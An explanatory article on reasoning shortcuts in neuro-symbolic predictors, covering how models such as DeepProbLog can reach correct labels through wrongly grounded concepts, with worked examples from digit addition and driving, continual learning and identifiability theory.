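# Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models trained with logical constraints

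## What is a reasoning shortcut?

A reasoning shortcut is a fault of neuro-symbolic models, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. The network predicts named properties from a raw input such as a photograph, and the rules turn those properties into an answer. In a model with a reasoning shortcut, the answers are right and agree with the rules, but the properties do not mean what their names suggest. For example, the output named "red light" may turn on when the photograph shows a pedestrian. Most research on reasoning shortcuts concerns neuro-symbolic predictors, which classify inputs under known constraints.

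### From image to label

Suppose a car must decide from a dashcam image whether to stop. An engineer could train an ordinary neural network to map the image directly to a decision, but nothing would require the decision to follow traffic law. A neuro-symbolic predictor instead works in two steps. First, a neural network called the concept extractor maps the image to probabilities for a short list of concepts, which here are the named, discrete properties "red light", "green light" and "pedestrian". An inference layer then derives the final answer, called the label, from those concepts using rules that people have written in advance, called the knowledge. Here the knowledge is a single rule: the car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian.

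The training data usually consist of inputs and labels, without annotations for the concepts. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) attributes this to the expense of having people annotate every image with every concept. Sometimes annotation looks infeasible. For example, a "danger" detector for self-driving cars would require someone to list every dangerous scenario beforehand (Chang, Flokas et al., 2023, *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem*). Many researchers also expected the rules to make up for the missing annotations. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari et al., 2023) describes it as the general consensus that prior knowledge keeps models from learning the wrong concepts.

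Whether it does depends on how the inference layer gets from uncertain concepts to a label. The extractor gives a probability to every combination of concept values, and the knowledge settles which label each combination entails. The probability of a label is then the total probability of the combinations that entail it:

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over all concept combinations c that entail y

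where x is the input and y the label. (If the rules leave several labels open for one combination, the formula needs an extra normalising constant.) DeepProbLog, a programming language that joins neural networks to probabilistic logic, computes labels this way. Other predictors apply the rules as a penalty during training, some of them in fuzzy logic.

In the survey's driving example, the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The probability of a red light and a pedestrian together is then 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, of a red light alone 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and of a pedestrian alone 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. All three combinations entail "stop", so the probability of "stop" is their sum, 0.92. The probability of "go" is the remaining 0.08, when there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The probability of a green light doesn't affect these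 totals because the rule gives the same label with or without one.

Training adjusts the network to raise the probability of the recorded label. The label "stop" doesn't specify which of the two concepts is present, so the 0.92 can grow to 1 through any shift of probability towards the three "stop" combinations, whichever of them is true. If r and p are the two concept probabilities, the probability of "stop" is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). For this image, its slope is 0.8 in r and 0.1 in p. Both are positive, so a training step raises the probability of "pedestrian" a little even if the road is empty. A "go" label is more informative because only one combination entails it, the one in which both concepts are absent.

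### Adding digits

The field's other standard task, MNIST-Addition, has lower stakes and is easier to analyse. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced it along with the language of the same name. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the label is their sum. The network must learn to recognise digits even though the training examples don't label them individually.

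This can work very well. In the extended version of the paper, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the system reached 97.2% accuracy after training on 30,000 pairs, compared with 93.5% for an ordinary network that had to learn addition itself. With 300 pairs, the accuracies were 67% and 24%. The same digit reader, with no further training, then scored 93.4% on sums of two-digit numbers, which it could hardly have done if it had mixed up the digits.

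This works because, when one network reads each image separately and the training data contain every pair, the sums determine how each digit must be read. The pair (0, 0) has the sum 0, so the network must read a zero as 0. The pair (0, 1) has the sum 1, so the network must read a one as 1, and the same reasoning extends to every digit up to 9. The argument can fail when pairs are missing. The survey's toy version keeps only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Sixty readings of these four digits fit both sums, and only one is correct.

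*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DeepProbLog learns a wrong reading of the digits in practice when trained on four pairs of digits with the sums 6, 10, 10 and 12. Even training on every possible pair does not quite rule out wrong readings, because a network that takes in both images at once can swap the left and right digits, which leaves every sum unchanged.

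### Pedestrians as red lights

In the addition task, a fuller training set and a suitable network therefore rule out the shortcuts. The problem is worse in the driving task, which researchers derive from BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam images, by keeping only the three concepts above and the one rule. A model could switch on its "red light" output for both red lights and pedestrians, and never switch on its "pedestrian" output.

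| What is on the road | Concepts the model predicts | Label the rule derives | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | go | go |
| Red light only | red light | stop | stop |
| Pedestrian only | red light | stop | stop |
| Both | red light | stop | stop |

The four rows cover every possible case, since green lights, which this model recognises correctly, don't affect the label. The rule is correct and no image has a wrong label, yet the model gives every recorded label a probability of 1, the highest value the training objective allows. The intended model scores the same. Collecting more images only repeats the four rows, and the model is also perfectly accurate when tested on new images with the same rule. A model that swaps the two concepts, taking red lights for pedestrians and pedestrians for red lights, does equally well.

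Training need not end in a shortcut. The intended concepts and those of a shortcut satisfy the formula equally well, so something else, such as the network's architecture or its random starting point, determines which ones the network learns. The survey finds many published cases in which standard training produced a shortcut, but it also notes that the frequency in real applications is hard to gauge.

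The result is surprising mostly because of the symbols' names. In an ordinary logic program, the symbol `red_light` means what the programmer uses it to mean. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, the same symbol is attached to one output of a network, and its name appears nowhere in the training objective. Only the rule constrains that output, and `red_light` and `pedestrian` are interchangeable in the rule.

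The survey informally defines a reasoning shortcut as a case where a predictor reaches accurate labels that comply with the knowledge but grounds its concepts incorrectly. Grounding is the link between a concept inside the model and what it should denote in the input. Shortcuts occur only when the knowledge allows the right label to follow from wrong concepts and the extractor is flexible enough to learn those concepts. A model that gets both its concepts and its labels wrong is just badly trained, which shows in its error rate. A shortcut can go unnoticed until someone reuses the model's concepts under another rule, such as one that lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency.

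### Other faults with the same name

The term "shortcut" already had a meaning in machine learning. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their examples include a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them, and a pneumonia detector that identified the hospital from marks such as a metal token on the X-ray and then relied on how common pneumonia was there. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) adds image classifiers that relied on photographers' tags. In each case, the network uses an input feature that happens to accompany the label but is not a proper basis for predicting it.

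A picture of a cow on a beach exposes the grass rule, but no picture's label can expose the driving shortcut, because the network responds to exactly the right things on the road and only assigns them to the wrong concepts. New data can catch the addition shortcut, as they can an ordinary one, since reading 2 as 4 and 4 as 3 gives 7 instead of 6 for the new pair (2, 4). Even so, the network tells the four digits apart and relies on no irrelevant feature.

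Ordinary shortcuts and reasoning shortcuts also arise for different reasons. Researchers usually explain ordinary shortcuts by their simplicity. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a network that could learn either a true but complicated signal or a simpler feature that correlates with it, and proves that under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, the simpler feature eventually suppresses the signal. A reasoning shortcut doesn't need to be simpler than the intended solution, because it already fits the training objective equally well. The two faults can also occur together. For example, an extractor might confuse pedestrians with red lights and also detect pedestrians by the zebra crossing under their feet.

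The phrase "reasoning shortcut" predates its neuro-symbolic use. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, applied it to multi-hop question answering, where a system must combine facts from several documents. One of their questions asks what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted in 1992 by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. The system is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then look up his award. But only one of the supplied documents mentions such a vote, so a system can match the keywords and answer "World's Best Goalkeeper" without identifying the father. Of 50 sampled questions that required such a linking step, 26 could be answered by keyword matching. When Jiang and Bansal added decoy documents that defeat this matching, a baseline model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42% to 27%.

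The question-answering system skips a step of the reasoning, although the names in its documents refer to the right people. A neuro-symbolic predictor has nearly the opposite fault, since it carries out every step its rules prescribe but applies them to incorrect concepts.

### How the idea took shape

The survey lists the 2018 DeepProbLog paper among the early reports of reasoning shortcuts, but only the 2019 version reports them clearly. In one of its tasks, the network was trained on sets of three images of digits, given only that the third digit was the sum of the first two. It soon read every image as 0, which satisfies the constraint because 0 + 0 = 0. The paper describes this as a pitfall of supervising a model only at the level of the logic, and fixes it by adding a training term that rewards varied outputs.

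Another task in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* is closer to the modern idea of a reasoning shortcut. Each image showed two different coins and was labelled "same" or "different", and two networks each had to learn to classify one coin as heads or tails. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, since either network can take either coin and "heads" can stand for either side. In 100 runs without labels for individual coins, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found one of the other three. The intended solution therefore made up a quarter of the 44 successful runs, the proportion expected by chance.

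SATNet is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. Its developers had reported that it could solve Sudoku puzzles from images, but Chang and colleagues, in work that first appeared in 2020, found that the training code leaked the identities of the printed digits to the network. Accuracy fell to 0% once they removed the leak. Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, got the system working again with a pre-training stage that needs no digit labels. SATNet's grounding failure was not a reasoning shortcut in the strict sense, though it is often listed as one, because the Sudoku answers were wrong too.

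Marconato and colleagues introduced the term "reasoning shortcuts" in a 2023 paper on continual learning (training on a sequence of tasks). They used it for concepts with unintended meanings that still classify every training example correctly. They also proved that a predictor fits its training data as well as possible if and only if, on every example, all the concept combinations to which it gives any probability are consistent with the knowledge and the recorded label. The intended concepts meet this condition, but many others may too. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) concluded that labels alone cannot, in general, identify the correct concepts. Later that year, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, by Marconato and colleagues, gave the first systematic theory of shortcuts, which traces them to four factors: the knowledge, the concept combinations that occur in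 the data, the training objective and the architecture of the extractor.

Later work has looked more closely at the constraints. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) attributes shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In its example, a small addition problem over the digits 0 to 3, a model can swap 1 and 2 without violating any constraint. The survey *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, 2026) brings a scattered literature under one set of definitions.

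## What harm do wrong concepts do if the labels are right?

The survey by Marconato and colleagues lists four advantages of neuro-symbolic predictors: accurate labels, labels that comply with the knowledge, concepts that engineers can reuse elsewhere, and decisions that people can trace back to readable concepts. A reasoning shortcut leaves the labels accurate and compliant, but it can ruin the other two advantages because they depend on what the concepts mean.

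### Accuracy and compliance

A model with wrong concepts but right labels is, by definition, still accurate on familiar data. It also still complies with the rules, but this guarantees less than it might seem, because some rules concern only labels. In the full version of the driving task, for example, the model chooses among "forward", "stop", "left" and "right", and one rule excludes "forward" whenever the label is "stop". A fixed inference layer can enforce that rule whatever the concepts mean.

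Other rules connect labels to concepts, such as the rule to stop for pedestrians. For these rules, the layer guarantees only that the label is consistent with the predicted concepts. If the extractor fails to detect a pedestrian on an otherwise clear road, the model outputs "go" and still satisfies the rules. Predictors trained with the Semantic Loss lack even this guarantee on new inputs, with or without a shortcut, because the loss is a penalty that applies only during training.

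### A new rule

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the driving model into an autonomous ambulance. The concept extractor is unchanged, but a new rule lets the ambulance ignore red lights in an emergency, though it must still stop for pedestrians. The table shows the results for two shortcuts from the driving task. The "merged" model reports every pedestrian as a red light, and the "swapped" model reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians.

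| On the road during an emergency | Correct action | Merged model | Swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | go | go |
| Red light only | go | go | stop |
| Pedestrian only | stop | go | go |
| Both | stop | go | stop |

The merged model never stops in an emergency because its "pedestrian" output never turns on. The swapped model drives at a lone pedestrian and waits at a red light when nobody is in the road. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) tested an emergency rule on computer-generated street scenes. Under this rule, DeepProbLog's label score fell from 0.80 to 0.62, though networks without built-in rules also got worse.

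The same thing happens in arithmetic. The network that reads 2 as 4 and 3 as 1 computes 2 × 3 as 4 when someone reuses it for multiplication.

Confusing two concepts does harm under a new rule only if the rule treats them differently. A car that must stop for every kind of obstacle can safely confuse one kind with another. The survey therefore advises developers to focus on high-stakes distinctions, such as pedestrians versus red lights.

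### Learning one task after another

In continual learning, the model can store only a few examples from earlier tasks. A well-known difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task overwrites what the network needs for the old ones. Shortcuts add another difficulty. Suppose the merged driving model must learn about stop signs, which also require the car to stop. Its "red light" output already stands for two things, and further training may make it stand for stop signs as well.

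Marconato and colleagues measured the effect in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*. They first used a sequence of nine addition tasks that allows no shortcuts. Each task had two possible sums, from 0 and 1 in the first to 16 and 17 in the last. They used several methods to limit forgetting, including DER++, which replays stored examples along with their labels and the old model's outputs. After the last task, DeepProbLog with DER++ gave the right sum for 62% of test pairs, averaged over all nine tasks, and recognised 77% of the digits. A similar network that had to learn addition itself reached 18% and 54%, even though it had digit annotations for a tenth of its data. The rules helped a lot here, partly because the inference layer is fixed and training on new tasks does not change how it adds.

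Two further benchmarks do allow shortcuts. One has two addition tasks, the first with only the pairs 0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8, and the second with all pairs of odd digits. A handwritten 4 looks like a 9, and a network that reads it as 9 must then read 6 as 1, 8 as 3, 0 as 5 and 2 as 7 to get the four sums right. These readings are all odd digits, which the network learns to recognise correctly from the second task. The trained model can then solve both tasks using only five of its ten outputs.

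The model gets every pair of one odd and one even digit wrong. The correct sum is odd, but the model classifies every digit as an odd number, so it always computes an even sum. Among the pairs of even digits that were not in its training data, it gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right.

The other benchmark consists of computer-generated pictures of two objects. The model must tell whether the objects share a colour, a shape, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduces two new colours and two new shapes that don't appear in later tasks. Two colour outputs are enough for any one task, so the model can treat red and green as the same colour as long as they never appear together.

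The remedy that Marconato and colleagues propose is concept rehearsal, which they build into a method called COOL. Ordinary replay protects the old labels. COOL also stores the old model's concept probabilities for each replayed example and adds this penalty to the training loss, averaged over those examples:

α · KL(p_new(c | x) ‖ p_old(c | x)) − β · log p_new(y | x)

The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, and grows as the new concept probabilities move away from the old ones. The second term is ordinary replay of the label y, and the weights α and β balance the two terms. A theorem justifies this approach by showing that, on past tasks, the new model's loss can exceed the old model's by at most a constant times the total distance between their concept probabilities. This holds for any task rules, provided both models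 give every recorded label nonzero probability.

Rehearsal preserves wrong concepts as effectively as right ones, so COOL also needs concept annotations for a few examples. The next table compares COOL with DER++ when both receive annotations for 1% of the training data (about 30 examples per task for the digits and 12 for the objects). All figures are percentages after the last task.

| Benchmark | Method | Correct labels | Correct concepts | Correct labels on new combinations |
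|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DER++ | 76.8 | 49.0 | 5.9 |
| Digits | COOL | 67.9 | 77.7 | 53.2 |
| Objects | DER++ | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| Objects | COOL | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |

On the objects, COOL and DER++ predict labels about equally well, but COOL recognises four times as many concepts and copes far better with new combinations. Even with ten times as much annotation, DER++ gets only 20% of the object concepts right, because each new task corrupts the concepts it had learned from earlier annotations. COOL also fails without any annotations, getting 8.5% of the concepts right.

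DeepProbLog tended to learn the same wrong concepts for the even digits when it trained on both digit tasks at once without concept annotations, so forgetting does not create them.

### Formal verification

Testing covers a finite number of inputs, while formal verification aims to prove that a network behaves properly on all of them. This requires an exact statement of the property, and nobody can write down in terms of pixels what a stop sign is. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use a second network in place of the definition. If f is the network that drives the car and g is a network that detects stop signs, the property becomes:

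if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

Their tool translates both networks into constraints and searches for an image x that breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds for every possible input. But the property is defined in terms of f and g, so it applies to real stop signs only as far as g recognises them.

Suppose an engineer uses the merged driving model's definition of "pedestrian" to check whether the ambulance always stops when that concept is on. The concept is never on, so the proof would be valid even though the ambulance doesn't stop for pedestrians during an emergency. With the swapped model the proof also goes through, but it shows only that the ambulance stops at red lights.

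Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two networks don't share systematic errors. This is sensible when people label the stop signs directly. It would help much less if g were taken from another neuro-symbolic predictor that had learned from "stop" and "go" labels under the same traffic rule, because the new data would leave the same ambiguity.

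### Explanations

If the merged model meets a pedestrian on a road without traffic lights, it stops and gives a red light as the reason. This explanation correctly describes the computation, because the "red light" output did produce the decision, but there is no red light on the road.

Anyone who compares the explanation with the picture will notice the mistake, but someone who has only the log of decisions, perhaps after an accident, cannot detect it. Spot checks can also miss it if they happen to cover only junctions with red lights, where the merged model's explanation is correct.

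### Swapped symbols in reinforcement learning

The same ambiguity arises when an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) places an agent in a grid world modelled on Minecraft. The agent receives a formal description of its task but no information about what the items in it look like. In one task, the agent must visit a pickaxe, a lava cell and a door in any order.

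The description is a reward machine, an automaton that changes state as the agent reaches the required items and gives higher rewards in states closer to completion. A neural network assigns each observation one of five symbols: the three required items, a gem and an empty cell. The network learns by matching the automaton's predicted rewards to the ones the agent received. Rewards for partial progress matter because, with a reward only at the end, the network could learn at most that the last item was one of the three.

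Even with these rewards, the network can get the names wrong. The three required items can exchange names in six ways, counting the correct one. The gem and the empty cell don't affect the task, so each can take either of the two remaining names, which gives four possibilities for each of the six. Of the 5⁵ = 3,125 possible readings, 24 predict every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues call such errors unremovable because no amount of exploration can expose them.

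They counted about 27 fitting readings across their easier class of tasks and 6 across the harder class. They consider these numbers relatively low, while the survey, which Umili co-wrote, calls the number of shortcuts extremely high. The counts are less than 1% of all conceivable readings, but only one reading in each task is the intended one.

Despite the ambiguity, the agents performed nearly as well as agents that knew the true symbols from the start, and generally much better than agents that had only a recurrent network and no task description. Swapping "pickaxe" and "lava" does no harm if the agent has to visit both. But in a new task that required it to fetch the pickaxe and avoid the lava, the agent would head for the lava. The survey warns that swapped symbols can damage transfer in this way, but Umili and colleagues did not measure this, because each agent learned a single task.

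### When only the labels matter

These agents support the view that many shortcuts are harmless in practice. Marconato and colleagues accept it for applications that need only accurate and valid labels. Better concepts can even come with less accurate labels. In the two-task digit experiment, COOL recognised far more digits than DER++ but gave fewer correct sums on the kinds of pairs that both had trained on (68% against 77%), so a developer who needed only those sums would do better with the shortcut.

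That developer would have to be sure that the inputs will contain only familiar combinations of concepts. In that experiment, the accuracy of DER++ fell to 6% on new pairings of digits, even though the ten digits and the rule of addition were the same as in training.

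## When do correct labels guarantee correct concepts?

Marconato and colleagues (2023) showed how to check before training whether the labels can guarantee correct concepts in an idealised version of the task, by counting the wrong groundings that fit every label. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that if this count is zero and the inference layer meets one further condition, any model that fits the labels perfectly has the correct concepts. Statisticians call such concepts identifiable, which means that unlimited data would determine them.

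### Assumptions

Let x be an input, g its true combination of concepts and y its label. In the driving task with two concepts, g = (1, 0) stands for a red light without a pedestrian. The survey by Marconato and colleagues makes three assumptions about x, g and y:

- The concepts contain everything in the input that matters for the label: p(y | x, g) = p(y | g).
- The input determines the concepts: g = f*(x), where f* is the ideal concept extractor.
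- Each combination of concepts has exactly one label: y = β(g), where the function β expresses the knowledge.

Digit addition meets all three conditions. A legible digit has one value, two digits have one sum, and the handwriting doesn't affect the sum. Real driving can violate each condition. A van may hide a pedestrian from the camera. At an amber light, the rules may allow both "stop" and "go". The car may also have to stop for a fallen tree, which is not on the list of concepts.

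The theory also assumes that the model uses the right rules, the right list of concepts and unlimited training data. Only the support of the data then matters, meaning the set of true concept combinations that occur in them at all.

### The concept map

A neural network has far too many weights for anyone to list its possible solutions. The theory therefore leaves out the images and looks only at what the network does to the concepts. For a concept extractor f, the concept map α is defined as

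α(g) = the average of f(x) over all inputs x whose true concepts are g

Since f(x) is a probability distribution over concept combinations, α(g) is one too. For the ideal extractor, α is the identity, α(g) = g. If α sends every g to a single combination with probability 1, it is deterministic and can be written as a lookup table. For the merged driving model, this table maps (0, 1) (pedestrian only) to (1, 0) (red light only).

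Unlike networks, lookup tables are finite in number. Two yes-or-no concepts have four combinations, and each can go to any of the four, which makes 4⁴ = 256 tables. Marconato and colleagues prove that each table corresponds to exactly one extractor on the training inputs, namely the one that treats all images with the same true concepts alike. They also prove that the extractor fits the labels perfectly if and only if its table does. Since a perfect fit gives probability only to combinations that entail the recorded label, the table has to satisfy

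β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support

The identity always passes this test, so subtracting it leaves the shortcuts:

number of deterministic shortcuts = (number of available maps α that pass the test) − 1

The available maps are those the extractor's architecture can produce. A task admits deterministic shortcuts if the count is at least 1. The survey's condition is "greater than 1", which is a slip because its formula already subtracts the identity map. The count is the same for DeepProbLog and the other standard predictors, since they all derive the same label when the extractor assigns all probability to one set of concept values.

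### Four counts

Some tasks are small enough to count by hand.

| Task | Extractor | Maps that fit | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving with two concepts, all combinations | any map | 27 | 26 |
| XOR of two bits, all combinations | any map | 16 | 15 |
| XOR of two bits, all combinations | reads each bit separately | 2 | 1 |
| 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 | one shared digit reader | 60 | 59 |
| The same, with 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | one shared digit reader | 1 | 0 |

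In the driving task, three combinations entail "stop" and one entails "go". An unrestricted extractor can map each "stop" combination to any of the three, but must map the "go" combination to itself. That gives 3³ × 1 = 27 maps. One is correct and the other 26 are shortcuts, including the merged and swapped models. Another shortcut reports both a red light and a pedestrian whenever either is present.

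The same reasoning works for any task whose data contain every combination. If N combinations share a label, there are Nᴺ ways to map each of them to a combination with that label, and multiplying these numbers over all labels gives the total. For example, if the extractor also predicts green lights, which the rule ignores, six combinations entail "stop" and two entail "go", so 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 maps fit the labels. For the full driving benchmark with its 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues count 7⁷ × 280²⁸⁰ maps for the "forward" and "stop" labels alone, a number with 692 digits.

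XOR, or exclusive or, is 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are equal. Two bit pairs produce each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps from true pairs to predicted pairs give correct labels. One shortcut maps every equal pair to (0, 0) and every unequal pair to (0, 1), so its first predicted bit is always 0. If a single network reads each bit separately, it can read bits correctly, flip them, always answer 0 or always answer 1. The two constant readings fail because they make all pairs equal. Flipping both bits leaves their XOR unchanged, so one shortcut remains. With three bits, that shortcut also disappears because flipping all three changes their XOR.

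In the toy addition task, one network reads all the digits and is trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as anything from 0 to 9, and the first sum then determines its reading of 5. It can read 3 as anything from 0 to 5, and the second sum then determines its reading of 2. So 10 × 6 = 60 maps from these four digits to readings satisfy both sums. The other six digits are unconstrained, so a count over all ten would be a million times larger.

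Adding the training example 5 + 5 = 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4 as well. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 then forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2. Both examples are needed, because six maps still fit the data if only one is added.

### The four causes

The formula shows how each of the four causes in the 2023 theory affects the number of shortcuts.

The knowledge determines how many concept combinations share a label. In the survey, Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for the same pair of yes-or-no concepts. Under y = c₁ or c₂, which is the driving rule, 27 maps fit. Under y = 2c₁ + c₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, from 0 to 3, so the label determines both concepts and only the identity fits. This example is less encouraging than it looks, because recording such labels amounts to annotating the concepts.

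The support matters because a map has to give the correct label only for combinations that occur in the training data. Suppose no training image shows a red light and a pedestrian together. An unrestricted extractor can then map that combination to any of the four, and the number of fitting maps rises from 27 to 3 × 3 × 1 × 4 = 36. One of them is correct on all three combinations in the data but maps the fourth to an empty road. This map is also a shortcut under the survey's definition, even though the model makes no errors on its training data.

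The even digits in the continual-learning benchmark (0 + 6, 4 + 6, 2 + 8 and 4 + 8) are a less extreme case of missing combinations. A shared digit reader's choice for 4 fixes all its other readings, and only the choices from 4 to 9 keep every digit between 0 and 9. Six maps therefore fit, five of them shortcuts. (Marconato and colleagues give seven maps for the same sums, which is one too many.)

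Training on more digit combinations helps some extractors more than others. A network that takes in both images at once can treat each pair of digits as a separate case, so it can map (5, 5) to any of the nine pairs that add up to 10, regardless of how it maps (4, 5). Even when such a network has seen all 100 pairs, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ maps from true to predicted pairs give the correct sums, whereas only the identity map does for an extractor that applies the same digit classifier to each image.

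The third cause is the training objective. If it rewards only correct labels, every map that passes the test is optimal. A developer can exclude some of these maps by adding a reconstruction term, which rewards the model if a second network can redraw the image from the predicted concepts. A map that merges two combinations scores badly on this term, because the predicted concepts don't determine which of the two to draw. This assumes that the second network can't get the missing information elsewhere, for example from variables meant to carry handwriting style. For the two-concept driving task, the term reduces the 27 maps to 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, excluding the merged model but not the swapped one. In the toy addition task, it leaves 36 of the 60 maps.

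Finally, the extractor's architecture determines which maps it can learn. Marconato and colleagues tested this on digit addition with all pairs, training DeepProbLog until they had 30 models that fit the labels almost perfectly. With an unrestricted extractor, 96.7% of the models had learned a shortcut, while none had with a disentangled extractor. These results are consistent with the counts of possible shortcuts, which are very large in the first case and zero in the second.

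Digits suit this restriction because they come in separate images. In the driving task, if the "red light" output could respond only to red lights and the "pedestrian" output only to pedestrians, the identity would be the only mapping that fits the labels. But to build such outputs, an engineer would already have to know which parts of the image show red lights and which show pedestrians. It is easier to split the image into objects and have a single network classify them all, but that isn't enough, because the network can still classify every pedestrian as a red light.

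### Mixtures of shortcuts

A real extractor may not map each true combination of concepts to a single predicted one, as a lookup table would. For an image of a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, it might give a probability of one half each to "red light only" and "pedestrian only". Both combinations entail "stop", so the label still has a probability of 1. Another network might give one combination a probability of 1 for every image, but identify only half of the pedestrians correctly, say those in dark coats, and classify the others as red lights. Because α averages over images, the two networks have the same concept map.

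Such mixtures are easy to construct in probabilistic logic, where the probability of a label is a sum of concept probabilities. Suppose the extractors f₁ and f₂ both give the correct label a probability of 1. The mixture λf₁ + (1 − λ)f₂, with λ between 0 and 1, gives it

λ × 1 + (1 − λ) × 1 = 1

Two deterministic solutions therefore produce infinitely many mixed ones. DeepProbLog cannot represent all of them, because it treats the concepts as independent. If it gave "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each, it would also give "neither" a probability of one quarter, and the probability of "stop" would drop to three quarters. It can still represent mixtures of maps that differ in a single concept. For example, it can assign a probability of one to a red light that isn't there and an intermediate probability to a pedestrian.

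For probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse, that under the assumptions above every perfect fit is a mixture of deterministic ones. This result depends on each combination having exactly one label. Suppose the rules allow both stopping and going at an amber light, and drivers stop half of the time. An extractor that gives "red light" and "green light" a probability of one half each would match the recorded behaviour exactly, although neither reading alone would. Counting deterministic shortcuts would miss this mixed shortcut.

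### From a zero count to correct concepts

If every perfect fit is a mixture of deterministic ones, and the identity is the only deterministic one, then the identity is the only perfect fit. Bortolotti and colleagues extend this argument beyond probabilistic logic. They require the inference layer to satisfy a property they call extremality, which means that spreading probability across concept combinations with different labels always makes the label prediction worse.

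To state it exactly, let M be the highest probability that the layer gives to any label. Take two combinations c and c′ whose most likely labels differ, and an extractor that gives probability λ to c and 1 − λ to c′, with λ strictly between 0 and 1. Extremality requires that

M(λc + (1 − λ)c′) < max(M(c), M(c′))

In digit addition, the pair (0, 1) has the sum 1 and (0, 2) has the sum 2. If the extractor gives these pairs probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, DeepProbLog gives the sum 1 a probability of 0.6. If the extractor were certain of (0, 1), that probability would be 1. Splitting probability between concepts with different labels also lowers the top label's score under the Semantic Loss and in Logic Tensor Networks with the usual fuzzy operators.

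A layer that first rounds to the most likely combination lacks this property. It would give the sum 1 a probability of 1 in the same example, so training would not push the extractor's prediction of the second digit to become more confident. The inequality therefore has to be strict, as it is in the survey. The February 2025 version of the paper by Bortolotti and colleagues has "less than or equal", which the rounding layer would satisfy.

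The identifiability theorem holds under the three assumptions and extremality. If a task has no deterministic shortcuts, every predictor that attains the maximum likelihood has the identity as its concept map, and its extractor agrees with f* on the training inputs. Bortolotti and colleagues prove the theorem for a wider class of models that may also learn their rules, with a correspondingly looser notion of correct concepts.

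To see why the theorem holds, suppose a shared digit reader fits every sum perfectly but gives some images of a 4 a positive probability of being a 9. We can build a lookup table by choosing, for each digit, one reading that has positive probability, with 9 as the reading for 4. If the table got any sum wrong, the reader would also give that wrong sum positive probability, so it wouldn't fit the labels perfectly. The table therefore fits all the labels but isn't the identity, which contradicts the count of zero.

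This guarantee is useful only when the count is zero. With an unrestricted extractor, that happens only if every combination has its own label, because any two that share a label can be swapped without changing the output. Few useful rules meet this condition. Traffic law, for example, prescribes the same action in many different situations. The theorem is therefore mostly useful to developers who have already removed the shortcuts by other means, such as a restricted architecture, a richer objective or additional labels. With the theorem, they do not need to rule out mixtures separately.

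### What the theory leaves out

The number of solutions that fit doesn't show how likely training is to find any one of them. A network may learn the shortcut in every run on a task that has only one, and still usually learn the correct concepts on a task that has thousands. The formula treats all five shortcuts for the even digits alike because the lookup table has no information about what the digits look like, but the trained networks tended towards the one that reads 4 as 9.

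The theorem also doesn't account for how often each combination occurs. A combination belongs to the support however rare it is, and the theorem applies only to models that fit the whole support perfectly. Suppose 5 + 5 and 5 + 3 make up 1% of the examples in the toy addition task. A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets these two sums wrong and the others right, so it reaches 99% label accuracy while misreading every digit. The theorem excludes this network because a better fit exists, but training on finite data with an imperfect optimiser may still produce it. Guarantees for this case need bounds on the number of examples, which come from separate work in learning theory.

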